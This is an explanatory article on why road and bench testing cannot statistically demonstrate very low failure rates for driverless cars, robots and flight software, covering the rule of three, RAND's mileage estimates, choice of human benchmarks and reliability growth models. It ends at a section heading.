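# Statistical limits on demonstrating the safety of autonomous physical systems by testing

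## Failure rates, exposure and the basic limit on testing

An autonomous physical system, such as a driverless car or a robot that loads dishwashers, is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts in them without a person directing each movement. Anyone who builds, buys or licenses such a machine wants to know how often it will do serious harm. The obvious way to find out is to run it for a long time and count the failures. This works well for failures that happen every week, but badly for failures that should almost never happen. Researchers on nuclear and flight software had worked out why by the early 1990s, and the same result applies to cars.

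### Rates and severity

A failure rate is the expected number of failures of a stated severity per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of operation over which those failures are counted, measured in miles for a car, flight hours for an aircraft, or attempts for a robot that does separate tasks. For example, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) estimates that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million vehicle miles, which implies about 3.3 trillion miles of driving. For the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts the rate at 0.99. A whole country can measure a rate that low because it drives trillions of miles a year, but a developer with a hundred test cars can't drive enough miles to do the same.

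A failure rate means little without a specified severity, which can range from a scraped bumper to a death. Waymo (2025), which operates driverless taxis, focuses its public comparisons on crashes with any reported injury, crashes that set off an airbag, and crashes with a serious injury or worse. It has dropped police-reported crashes from its main display. Californian police data systematically omit crashes that damage only property, which makes comparison with other places difficult. More severe events are generally recorded more reliably but happen less often, and deaths are so rare that a test fleet may never be involved in one.

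### The Poisson model

Software failures can be treated as a matter of chance even though a program normally does the same thing when given the same input. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) locates the chance in the environment. A program that fails on a certain input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault, but nobody knows when that input will next occur. For example, a car whose software mishandles a ladder lying across the lane will do so every time, but nobody can predict when the car will meet one.

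The usual model for failures of this kind is the Poisson process. It assumes that the failure rate r stays constant and that a clean past neither raises nor lowers the chance of failure in the next mile. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach the key formula from single trials. Let each input carry the same small chance p of failure. The chance that n inputs in a row all go well is (1 − p)^n, and for small p and large n this is very nearly exp(−pn). With miles or hours in place of inputs, and the rate r in place of p:

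chance of no failure in n units = exp(−rn)

The expected number of failures is rn, the failure rate r multiplied by the exposure n. A car that averages one failure per million miles should expect one failure in a million miles of driving, but has a 37% chance of having none.

### The failure-free bound

Now suppose a system has come through a failure-free test, a run of n units in which no failure of the stated severity occurs. Which failure rates are still believable? A high rate would have made the clean run unlikely. So the tester picks a cut-off, by convention 5%, and rules out every rate at which a clean run would have had a smaller chance than that. The boundary lies where

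exp(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3.0, so r ≈ 3/n

This r is the upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the record at 95% confidence. By the same formula, showing that the rate is below r requires about 3/r units of exposure without a failure.

Doctors know the result as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have never seen a disastrous complication in a procedure. After n uneventful operations, for n above 30, the risk may still be as high as 3/n. The multiplier of 3 is for 95% confidence, and it rises to 4.6 for 99%. The University of York's *single event*, a note on the same problem, uses a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% in the upper tail and raises the multiplier to about 3.7. Published bounds for the same clean record can therefore differ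 by nearly a quarter even when both are correct.

A test with a failure in it still has value. Under the Poisson model the chance of exactly k failures is exp(−rn)(rn)^k/k!. To find the bound after one failure, one adds the chances of zero and one, sets exp(−rn)(1 + rn) equal to 0.05, and solves for rn, which comes to 4.74. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, lists the multipliers:

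| Failures allowed | Exposure needed for 95% confidence that the rate is below r |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/r |
| 1 | 4.74/r |
| 2 | 6.30/r |
| 3 | 7.75/r |

The tester has to fix the allowed number of failures in advance. If the tester keeps extending the test until the result is favorable, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. Several machines can share the work, since ten machines running for 100 hours each count the same as one running for 1,000. This shortens the calendar time but does not reduce the required exposure.

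### Three worked cases

The exact form is better for a small number of separate attempts. For a robot that has loaded a dishwasher 50 times without breaking anything, it is (1 − p)^50 = 0.05, which gives p = 5.8%. At that rate, the robot would break something on about one load in seventeen but still have a one-in-twenty chance of 50 clean loads. In a canteen that runs a hundred loads a week, it would break something about six times a week.

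The second case is a car that must have fewer than one failure of some kind per million miles. To show this, the tester needs 3 million miles with no failures, 4.74 million with at most one, or 7.75 million with at most three. Good systems often fail the shortest test. A car with half the target failure rate has only a 22% chance of driving 3 million miles without a failure, and a car with a tenth of the target rate has a 74% chance. With three failures allowed over 7.75 million miles, those chances rise to 46% and 99%. NIST also notes that short tests can be unfair to suppliers because they reject a lot of acceptable equipment through bad luck.

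Aviation is the extreme case. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) classifies failure conditions by severity and sets a tolerable frequency for each class. The last column below applies the rule of three to the highest rate allowed in each class.

| Severity | Typical effect | Tolerable rate per flight hour, in order of magnitude | Clean hours for 95% confidence |
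|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

Three billion hours is one aircraft flying continuously for about 340,000 years, or a thousand aircraft for 340 years. Butler and Finelli calculated in 1993 that even a target ten times looser would take more than 100 million hours of testing. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the target of one failure per billion hours from an overall goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours, shared among roughly 100 failure conditions that could each destroy a large aircraft. The target is also reasonable given the size of fleets. Littlewood and Strigini (1993)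 note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a single condition at that rate has about a 10% chance of occurring at least once among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

### What 95% confidence means

In classical statistics, a system's true failure rate is a fixed but unknown number. A 95% confidence level, as NIST explains, describes how often intervals calculated in the same way capture the true value over many samples. So "95% confidence that the rate is below one per million" does not mean that the particular system being tested has a 95% probability of being safe enough.

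A hypothetical example shows how much the test's 95% confidence level can differ from the share of passing designs that are safe enough. Suppose a hundred car designs each attempt to drive 3 million miles without a failure. Ninety have a true rate just above one failure per million miles and should not pass, while the other ten have a rate of one per 10 million miles. About 4.5 of the ninety will pass by luck, along with about 7.4 of the ten. Roughly twelve designs therefore pass with "95% confidence", and nearly two in five of those are not safe enough. If the batch had contained no good designs, every pass would have been false.

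Even specialists sometimes treat a confidence level as the probability that a claim is true. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, is otherwise very strict about when the statistics apply, but describes 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim holds. Calculating such a probability requires a view, formed before the test, of how likely the various failure rates are. Littlewood and Strigini prefer this approach. They model an observer who starts with no useful opinion about the failure rate. For that observer, t hours without failure give only an even chance of another t hours before the first failure, so 1,000 failure-free hours give an even chance of 1,000 more. This starting point also puts the 95% limit on the failure rate at 3/t, which may be part of why confidence and probability are so easily confused here. An observer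 who had good reason for optimism or suspicion before the test would get different results.

### The argument in four premises

The argument against relying on tests can now be set out in full.

1. The tolerable rate of serious failure is very low.
2. A test record bounds a failure rate only in proportion to its exposure.
3. Exposure before release is limited.
4. Past exposure counts as repeated trials of the system to be released.

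Therefore testing alone cannot demonstrate, before release, that the system is safe.

The first premise does not hold for every machine. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons are quite prone to failure, so a moderately dependable robot might already reduce the risk. Testing can be enough when the target is modest. Showing with 99% confidence that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000 takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, and showing fewer than one in 10,000 takes about 46,000. Littlewood reports a test of the larger size on the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England, though it came after licensing. Road deaths are rarer and require far more testing. At the American death rate for 2025, the rule of three gives about 270 million miles without a death, close to the figure that the research organisation RAND published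 for self-driving cars in 2016.

The second premise restates the formula 3/n. A claim ten times stronger requires ten times the exposure, and no cleverer analysis of the same failure-free record can change that. There is still no fixed level beyond which testing is useless. Each combination of claim and confidence level requires a certain amount of failure-free operation, and the question is whether someone can supply that much. Readers of the 1993 paper often credited it with a ceiling of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had set no such limit.

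The third premise therefore depends on money and time, so it could change. Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has weakened it for software, because engineers can now run very long tests on emulators. Other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment would detect a wrong output. For a machine whose failures depend on wet roads or slippery plates, an emulator also has to simulate the physical world accurately.

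The fourth premise, unlike the others, is a concession to testing. The rule of three treats the miles already driven as draws from the same process that will produce the miles to come. According to Ladkin, this requires the same distribution of inputs in the past record and in future use, a constant chance of malfunction, and a record that includes every failure. Even small departures from these conditions can invalidate the assumption. In one of Ladkin's examples, a rare combination of inputs switches a program into maintenance mode, where it no longer performs its critical function. The combination never appears in the supplier's records but occasionally appears in the new customer's data. The two sets of inputs otherwise match, yet the program fails in service at a rate that could not have been predicted from its history. If the fourth premise is false, the conclusion still holds, because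 the 3/n bound loses its justification and the tester usually knows less than the formula suggests.

These limits on testing do not mean that the system is unsafe. A car that never fails will complete its first million miles without a failure, but a car that fails on average once in 10 million miles has a 90% chance of doing the same, so nobody could tell them apart from that record. At 95% confidence, the same record is compatible with a rate as high as three failures per million miles. Littlewood distinguishes the reliability that engineers can achieve from the reliability that they can evaluate before deployment. The service records of airliners of the time had borne out their makers' advance claims. Littlewood judged the makers of the Ariane 5 rocket to be no less competent, but they got it wrong. Testing alone could not have separated the two cases before the first flight. For such systems,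 Littlewood and Strigini see a few honest options: to release the system with limited confidence, to hold it back, or to accept a looser requirement openly, at least for the first years of service.

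## How many miles would show a vehicle safer than human drivers

At the American death rate, the rule of three requires 270 million miles of driving if nobody dies during the test. But a large enough fleet will eventually kill someone, even if it is much safer than human drivers. In *Driving to safety*, a study for RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel, allowing for deaths during the test.

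Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars. Between 2009 and 2015 it drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and was involved in 11 crashes. At human rates, that distance would produce about one reported injury and one-seventieth of a death, so it provided almost no evidence about the fleet's injury or death rate. Kalra and Paddock used national figures for 2013 as their human benchmark: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The death rate for 2025 was almost the same, at 1.10, so their results for deaths hardly need updating.

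### RAND's three questions

Kalra and Paddock first asked how far a vehicle must drive without a failure to show that its failure rate is no higher than the human one. With C for the confidence level and F for the failure rate per mile, the answer is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

This is the exact form of the rule of three. For deaths, it gives 275 million miles at 95% confidence, 422 million at 99%, and 64 million at 50%, a level carmakers sometimes use for components.

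Next they asked how far a vehicle must drive to measure its failure rate to within 20%. A count of x failures has a standard deviation of about √x, so the margin of error at 95% confidence, as a share of the count, is 1.96/√x. For a margin of 20%, x must be (1.96/0.2)² = 96. The required distance is the distance over which 96 failures should occur:

n = (1.96/0.2)² / r

If the vehicle's death rate r equals the human rate, this comes to 8.8 billion miles.

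The question that matters most for policy is how far a vehicle must drive to show that it is safer than human drivers. Here H is the human rate and r is the vehicle's true rate, which the tester has to guess in advance:

n = r × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (H − r)²

The value 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and 0.842 sets the power at 80%. Power is the probability that the test detects an improvement of a given size when it exists. For a vehicle with a death rate 20% below the human rate, the test requires 11 billion miles.

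| Aim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, to show a rate no higher than the human one | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Show a rate 20% better than the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

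The estimates in years assume a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, or 21.9 million miles a year. No known fleet was that large in 2016. These estimates have become outdated much faster than the estimates in miles. By July 2026, Waymo had reported more than 220 million driverless miles, according to Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026), an article in a transport newsletter. RAND's hypothetical fleet would take about ten years to drive that far.

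### Where the billions come from

The figure of 11 billion miles assumes that the vehicle causes 20% fewer deaths than human drivers. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the safer vehicle about 99, a difference of 25. A count that averages 99 has a standard deviation of about 10, so chance could hide much of that difference. The formula gives the distance at which the difference equals 2.487 standard deviations, the sum of 1.645 and 0.842.

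Kalra and Paddock also give a figure of 5 billion miles for the same 20% improvement, which people often quote without its qualification. It comes from leaving the 0.842 out of the formula. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the vehicle should cause about 43, which is just low enough to be statistically significant. But even if the vehicle really is 20% safer, the count will exceed 43 about half the time, and the test will then fail.

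Writing A for the improvement, so that r = (1 − A)H, turns the formula into

n = (1 − A)/A² × 6.19/H

The formula divides by the square of the improvement, so halving the improvement roughly quadruples the miles required. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous". By this formula, showing that a vehicle halves the death rate would take 1.1 billion miles, and showing that it cuts the rate by 80% would take 177 million.

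### A vehicle that is 80% safer

The last of those figures, 177 million miles, can't be right. Over that distance, human drivers would cause 1.93 deaths on average, and the chance that they would cause none is exp(−1.93), or 14.5%. A vehicle could therefore complete the whole distance without a death and still not meet the 5% standard. Any vehicle, however safe, would need at least the 275 million miles in the first row of the table to meet it.

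The error comes from the normal approximation, which replaces the Poisson distribution with a bell curve. The approximation is accurate for large counts but inaccurate for small ones, and it gives an absurd result when there are no deaths. For x deaths in n miles, the approximate upper confidence bound is (x + 1.645√x)/n, which is zero when x = 0, so one mile without a death would prove perfect safety. Kalra and Paddock recommend the approximation only when the expected number of failures is above 30. Their formula for superiority meets that condition only for improvements of up to about 31%, but they plot the results up to 90%.

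In an exact test, the tester uses the previous section's multipliers for allowed failures to set the distances, then calculates the chance that the safer vehicle passes.

| Deaths allowed | Miles needed | Chance that a vehicle 80% safer passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 55% |
| 1 | 435 million | 75% |
| 2 | 578 million | 87% |

For 80% power the tester therefore needs about 580 million miles, more than three times what the approximation gives. Over that distance, shown in the last row, human drivers would average 6.3 deaths and the vehicle would average 1.26. The chance of two deaths or fewer at an average of 1.26 is exp(−1.26) × (1 + 1.26 + 1.26²/2), which is 87%. No distance gives exactly 80% because deaths come in whole numbers.

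The same procedure for other improvements, again with at least 80% power, shows where the approximation can be trusted:

| True improvement in the death rate | RAND's formula | Exact Poisson test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 215 billion miles | about 220 billion |
| 20% | 11 billion | about 13 billion |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 1.8 billion |
| 80% | 177 million | 580 million |
| 90% | 70 million | 435 million |

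Kalra and Paddock's conclusion still holds after the correction. They judged that a fleet of 100 cars could not practically show any reduction in deaths between 5% and 90%, and the exact figures make the task harder. But a vehicle far better than human drivers would need hundreds of millions of miles to show it, while one only somewhat better would need billions.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, criticized estimates by RAND, the driving-system maker Mobileye and the carmaker Volvo, mainly for using the bell curve. RAND had estimated 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement, Mobileye 30 billion for 99.9%, and Volvo 5 billion for 50%. Young instead used an exact method suited to between zero and ten fatal crashes, and concluded that fleets in California, the United States as a whole and China typically need only millions of miles. Sweden, where fatal crashes are already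 very rare, would require 1.9 billion.

Young is right about the distribution, but correcting it doesn't by itself lower the requirement. For the same question, the exact test needs more miles than the approximation at every improvement in the table. Young reaches smaller numbers mainly by asking a different question, which is how many miles would put a fleet's upper confidence bound below the human rate, given the number of fatal crashes it has actually had. For a fleet with no fatal crashes, the answer is close to RAND's 275 million. Young's variant of the exact method, called mid-P, counts only half the probability of the observed result, which lowers this to about 211 million at RAND's benchmark. With ten deaths, the requirement would be well above a billion miles. A power calculation accounts for the fact that a developer planning a test doesn't know how many deaths will occur.

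Deaths during the test increase the number of miles required, whichever statistical method is used. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) derives how many more miles are needed when the tester also has evidence from before the test.

### Which human drivers

The first premise of the argument against relying on tests is that the tolerable rate of serious failure is very low. For cars, that rate usually comes from a comparison with human drivers, and it can change considerably depending on which drivers are used.

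Kalra and Paddock included every motor vehicle on American roads in their benchmark. Motorcyclists die at a rate of about 23 per 100 million miles, some twenty times the overall rate, so leaving them out would lower the benchmark and raise the required mileage. They kept motorcycles in because all travel might one day be in autonomous vehicles, and because such vehicles could also save motorcyclists' lives. The benchmark is sensible for judging the technology's effect on the whole country, but less suitable for judging a taxi fleet that works in a few cities.

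The national average also includes people who should not be driving. *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) describes a vehicle that crashes at the average rate as "somewhere between drunk and sober". Goodall estimated the crash rate of a "model driver" who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious, using data from a study that put cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,500 volunteers. Model driving made up 18.7% of the driving but only 12.3% of the crashes. Including very minor crashes, the model driver's rate was 1,347 per 100 million miles, 33% lower than the rate of 2,020 for all driving.

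Nearly all of that difference came from attention. Sobriety alone lowered the rate only from 2,020 to 2,010. It would probably matter more for deaths, since Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes. But if the model driver's death rate is also 33% below average, a vehicle that is 80% safer than the average driver is only 70% safer than the model driver. The exact test would then need nearly 1.3 billion miles to show that the vehicle is safer than the model driver, compared with 580 million for the average driver.

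British law leans toward the stricter benchmark. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the standard of a "competent and careful" human driver, as Changing Lanes notes. That standard describes a way of driving, so someone would have to convert it into a crash rate before using it in a mileage test.

The age of the human drivers' cars also affects the comparison, because newer cars have automatic braking and better crash protection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a comparison of insurance claims by Di Lillo and colleagues. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than all human drivers, and 86% and 90% fewer than human drivers in the latest generation of cars. The percentages change little because Waymo's claim rates were far below those of both groups. But these rounded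 figures imply that drivers of the newer cars had roughly 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. An automated vehicle with only 20% fewer injury claims than the average human driver could therefore have no advantage over human drivers in newer cars.

The human benchmark also depends on where people drive. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2023), gives separate human benchmarks for Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. It leaves out highways, heavy vehicles and motorcycles because the driverless taxis then in service were passenger cars on surface streets. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) later added freeways. Even a county can be too large a unit. Chen and colleagues, whose work appears in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated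 Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues), studied one driverless service in San Francisco. During testing, it drove in areas with a lower human crash rate than the county average. After its commercial launch, it drove mostly in denser districts, where the human benchmark was more than 30% above the average. A service could therefore have a higher crash rate than the county benchmark but a lower one than human drivers on the same streets.

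Kalra and Paddock give several reasons to treat the human rate as uncertain, including that it changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, then rose to 1.20 by 2024 before falling again. They recommend a test that allows for uncertainty in both the human and autonomous vehicle rates, which would require even more miles. The random error in the national benchmark is tiny, about 1% either way for the 32,719 deaths in 2013, but random error is a serious problem for local benchmarks. For a city with 30 road deaths a year, the error in the annual rate is about 36% either way.

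The choice of comparison leaves room for abuse. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, the autonomous-vehicle safety specialist Koopman (2025) called the RAND paper dated and listed problems that researchers have since explored. One is that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering baseline, for example by counting only crashes where their car was mostly at fault, or by comparing easy driving with averages that include dangerous driving. Koopman also warned that any software update may invalidate earlier mileage. To address the baseline problem, Scanlon and colleagues suggest publishing the benchmark, the crash types and the power calculation before the miles accumulate, so that developers have less freedom to choose whichever comparison turns out well.

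### What to count

Even with an agreed group of drivers, the crash rate depends on whether one counts crashes or the vehicles involved in them. Suppose every fatal crash involves two cars and there is one such crash per 100 million vehicle miles. Cars are then involved in fatal crashes at a rate of two per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet that is exactly as safe would also record two, so it would look twice as dangerous as it is if compared with the published figure of one. Scanlon and colleagues call such comparisons mathematically invalid and recommend counting vehicles involved in crashes for both driverless and human-driven vehicles.

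RAND's benchmarks divide all deaths or all crashes by all vehicle miles, so they aren't quite comparable with a fleet's own crash record. This doesn't affect the formulas, which work for any rate, but the figure of 275 million miles depends on the benchmark.

Deaths also fit the Poisson model poorly, because it assumes that events occur independently and one crash can kill several people. Suppose that nine in ten fatal crashes kill one person and the tenth kills two. The average is 1.1 deaths per crash, so 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles correspond to 0.99 fatal crashes. A record without deaths requires only that no fatal crashes occur, so the failure-free requirement rises from 275 million to about 302 million miles. The number of deaths also varies more than the Poisson model allows, with a variance about 18% larger in this example, so tests that use total deaths overstate the confidence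 level. Young counted fatal crashes, which fit the model much better because one crash rarely causes another elsewhere.

RAND's table shows that demonstrating an improvement in injuries or minor crashes takes far fewer miles, but the human figures are less reliable. Including estimates of unreported cases raises Kalra and Paddock's benchmarks from 77 to 103 injuries and from 190 to 382 crashes per 100 million miles. Doubling the crash benchmark halves the distance needed to show a 20% improvement, from 65 million to about 32 million miles. Underreporting is a bigger problem for the slightest collisions. The federal reporting order of 2021 required developers to report any contact that caused any damage, whereas human drivers often settle minor damage privately. Scanlon and colleagues used two published estimates of the share of property-damage crashes that never reach the police, 60% and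 84%. These multiply the reported figure by 2.5 and 6.25, so a driverless car could be better than human drivers by one estimate and worse by the other.

### Better, no worse, or below a fixed rate

RAND's 11 billion miles are for a superiority test, which must show that the vehicle is safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock mention a non-inferiority test as an alternative. Such tests, also used for new drugs, must show only that the vehicle is not worse by more than a small margin, though everyone expects it to be better. With a margin of 10%, a vehicle that is really 20% safer would need about 5 billion miles by RAND's formula, instead of 11 billion. For a vehicle that is 80% safer, the reduction is small, from 580 million miles to about 525 million by the exact test. A vehicle exactly as safe as human drivers could never be shown to be superior, but could be shown to be non-inferior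 in about 57 billion miles.

A regulator could also set a fixed rate that doesn't depend on how human drivers perform in a particular year. Goodall reports a survey by Liu and colleagues of 499 residents of Tianjin, China. Half would accept a death rate for automated vehicles of 0.028 per 100 million miles, against 0.20 for human drivers. By the rule of three, showing the lower rate takes 10.7 billion miles without a death. Goodall advises caution with these numbers because Liu and colleagues told participants that American roads were about four times safer than they are.

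Families for Safe Streets, an American group of crash victims and bereaved families, proposes in *Safety First, Always* that before full commercial deployment, automated vehicles must have at least ten times fewer deaths, injuries and crashes than human drivers on average. They also must not have a higher rate than human drivers in any single set of operating conditions, meaning the places, speeds, weather and tasks for which the system is approved. According to Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026), the group argues that human drivers already cause tens of thousands of deaths a year, so matching them would preserve the harm that the technology should remove.

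Showing that a vehicle meets the tenfold requirement for deaths takes about 2.75 billion miles without a death. The requirement for each set of conditions is just as demanding if there are ten sets, because each needs its own 275 million miles without a death, for the same total. Changing Lanes, whose author contributed to the proposal and supports it, describes the same difficulty. The data will not show whether one fatal crash in a small area was bad luck or a sign of real danger. The article therefore recommends judging individual areas by injuries, crashes, insurance claims and traffic violations. That makes the rule measurable, but it relies on these more frequent events as a proxy for deaths.

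The first premise therefore holds for deaths under all of these aims, but its strength varies with the distance required. That distance ranges from 275 million miles to many billions, depending on which drivers the vehicle has to beat, by how much, and how much better it really is. The premise is much weaker for injuries and crashes, because a large fleet can drive the few million miles needed in weeks.

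### The cost of waiting

If the proof takes so long, a regulator might reasonably ask whether to require it. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out the best-known argument against waiting for a very high standard. It presents Nidhi Kalra and David Groves's report *The Enemy of Good*, which compares allowing automated vehicles when they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

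In one of Kalra and Groves's examples, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of American driving after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other example, regulation delays the cars until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. They reach 80% of driving faster, in 30 years, but save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Kalra and Groves ran 500 such scenarios. According to passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*, early release saved more lives in the short term under nearly all conditions, and in the long term under every combination they explored.

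These results depend on the model's inputs. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, state that their model does not predict how fast automated vehicles will spread or improve. The user supplies both rates, along with the growth of traffic, the safety of ordinary cars and whether older automated vehicles can be upgraded. In the two examples, much of the benefit of early release comes from the extra 20 years on the road and from cars that keep improving during that time. This improvement is assumed to come from miles driven, so wider use makes the cars safer sooner. If they improved just as much through small supervised fleets or simulation, waiting would lead to fewer additional deaths. If the early cars stopped improving at 10% safer than human drivers, early release would still save lives, but far fewer.

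A more basic problem is that the model assumes the vehicle's initial safety is known. By RAND's formula, confirming a 10% improvement in the death rate takes about 51 billion miles, or more than 2,300 years for the fleet of 100 cars. Nobody could therefore check before release whether a car meets the requirement of the policy that does best in the model. Regulators might believe a car is 10% safer than human drivers when it is actually 10% more dangerous. Kalra acknowledged in 2017 that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

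The harm from a mistake depends on how many of these cars are on the road. If they did 1% of American driving, human drivers would cause about 370 deaths a year over the same distance, so being wrong by 10% in either direction would mean about 37 lives a year. At half of all driving, it would mean more than 1,800. One percent of American driving is about 33 billion miles a year, which is enough to detect a 20% difference within months and a 10% difference in under two years. Limited release can therefore supply evidence that no test program could, with harm that is small on a national scale but falls on particular people. Kalra and Paddock recommended something similar in 2016, proposing pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

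Kalra thought the right threshold for release probably lay somewhere between slightly better than the average human driver and nearly perfect. A crash by even a fairly safe vehicle could provoke a backlash that stops the whole industry, so Kalra did not argue for release at the first sign of an advantage. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband co-founded Nuro, an autonomous vehicle company, and had worked on Google's driverless cars. It says that neither he nor the companies influenced the report.

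Families for Safe Streets addresses this argument by proposing deployment in stages. Vehicles two or four times safer than human drivers could operate in supervised pilots, and only full commercial deployment would require vehicles to be ten times safer. This keeps some of the benefit of early release while limiting the number of people exposed to a mistake. Delaying full deployment would still lose lives, as Kalra and Groves calculated, because a vehicle four times safer than human drivers would save lives if it were allowed everywhere.

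The debate was still going in December 2025, when Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* presented two medical comparisons. A neurosurgeon had written that doctors stop a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical, and that driverless cars had reached that point. A writer with a forthcoming book on driverless cars objected that regulators would halt a drug trial after so many deaths, and that a drug company could not excuse them by saying that cancer patients would have died anyway. Several of Schneier's readers replied, correctly as a matter of statistics, that trials compare deaths among treated patients with deaths in a control group. But pedestrians who cross the road in front of a driverless car, unlike trial patients, have not agreed to take part. Evidence that the cars save lives on average, however many miles it covers, doesn't settle whether that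 lack of consent matters.

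## Changing systems, shifting conditions and shared failures

The bounds given so far depend on the fourth premise, that past miles count as repeated trials of the vehicle that will go on sale. This requires that the system and the mix of situations stay the same and that failures occur independently. Developers of driverless cars regularly break all of these conditions.

### A system that never changes

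Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, began with the case most favorable to testing. A flight-control program must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, which means an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Engineers run several copies of the finished program under realistic conditions until one of them fails. If the program just meets the target, the test lasts this long on average:

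| Copies running at once | Average time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion hours (1.14 million years) |
| 10 | 1 billion hours (114,000 years) |
| 100 | 100 million hours (11,400 years) |
| 10,000 | 1 million hours (114 years) |

Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than ten copies of such systems. A test that stops at the first failure is the shortest possible, but it is very unreliable because the timing of a single failure depends largely on luck. A failure-free test would have to run three times as long to give 95% confidence.

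### Repairing faults during the test

In practice, engineers run a program until it fails, fix the bug and start again. A reliability growth model uses the results from each stage to predict the failure rate of the repaired program, so engineers don't have to test the final version from scratch.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data that Nagel and Skrivan had collected from six programs. They used a model in which each repair divides the failure rate by the same factor, which is about four for program A1. The last column below comes from their fitted line.

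| Stage of repair | Measured chance of failure per input | Chance according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.0026 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.0021 | 0.0044 |
| 5 | 0.0012 | 0.0011 |
| 6 | 0.00077 | 0.00026 |

A flight-control program that takes in ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in 10 hours. To meet the target, it can fail on no more than about 2.8 inputs in a quadrillion. According to the model, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs from A1 to reach that rate. The 23rd would cause a failure about once in 107 trillion inputs, so testers would wait an average of 340,000 years for it to appear. For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

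The model saves so little time because testers can only repair a bug after it has caused a failure. The last bug they must repair is, by definition, one that makes the program fail slightly too often. In A1 its rate is 3.4 times the target, so finding it takes about a third as long as waiting for one failure of a program that just meets the target. Faster improvement helps somewhat, but the best of the six programs still needed 45,000 years of testing, even though each repair divided its failure rate by 37.

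The fitted line also overstates A1's improvement. At the sixth stage, the measured failure rate was about three times the model's value. The last three repairs together cut the rate by a factor of only 3.4, whereas the model predicts a factor of 70. Extrapolating from the later repairs alone would put the number of repairs A1 needs far above 23.

Programs that receive inputs slowly are a partial exception, because testers can run them faster than real time. If A1 received one input a minute and testers ran it a thousand times faster, they would need 42 years to find the last bug that matters. A program that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test could meet the target after about 16 months of plain testing. But a car processes new sensor data many times a second, and what it senses next depends on what it has just done.

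### Whether an update resets the count

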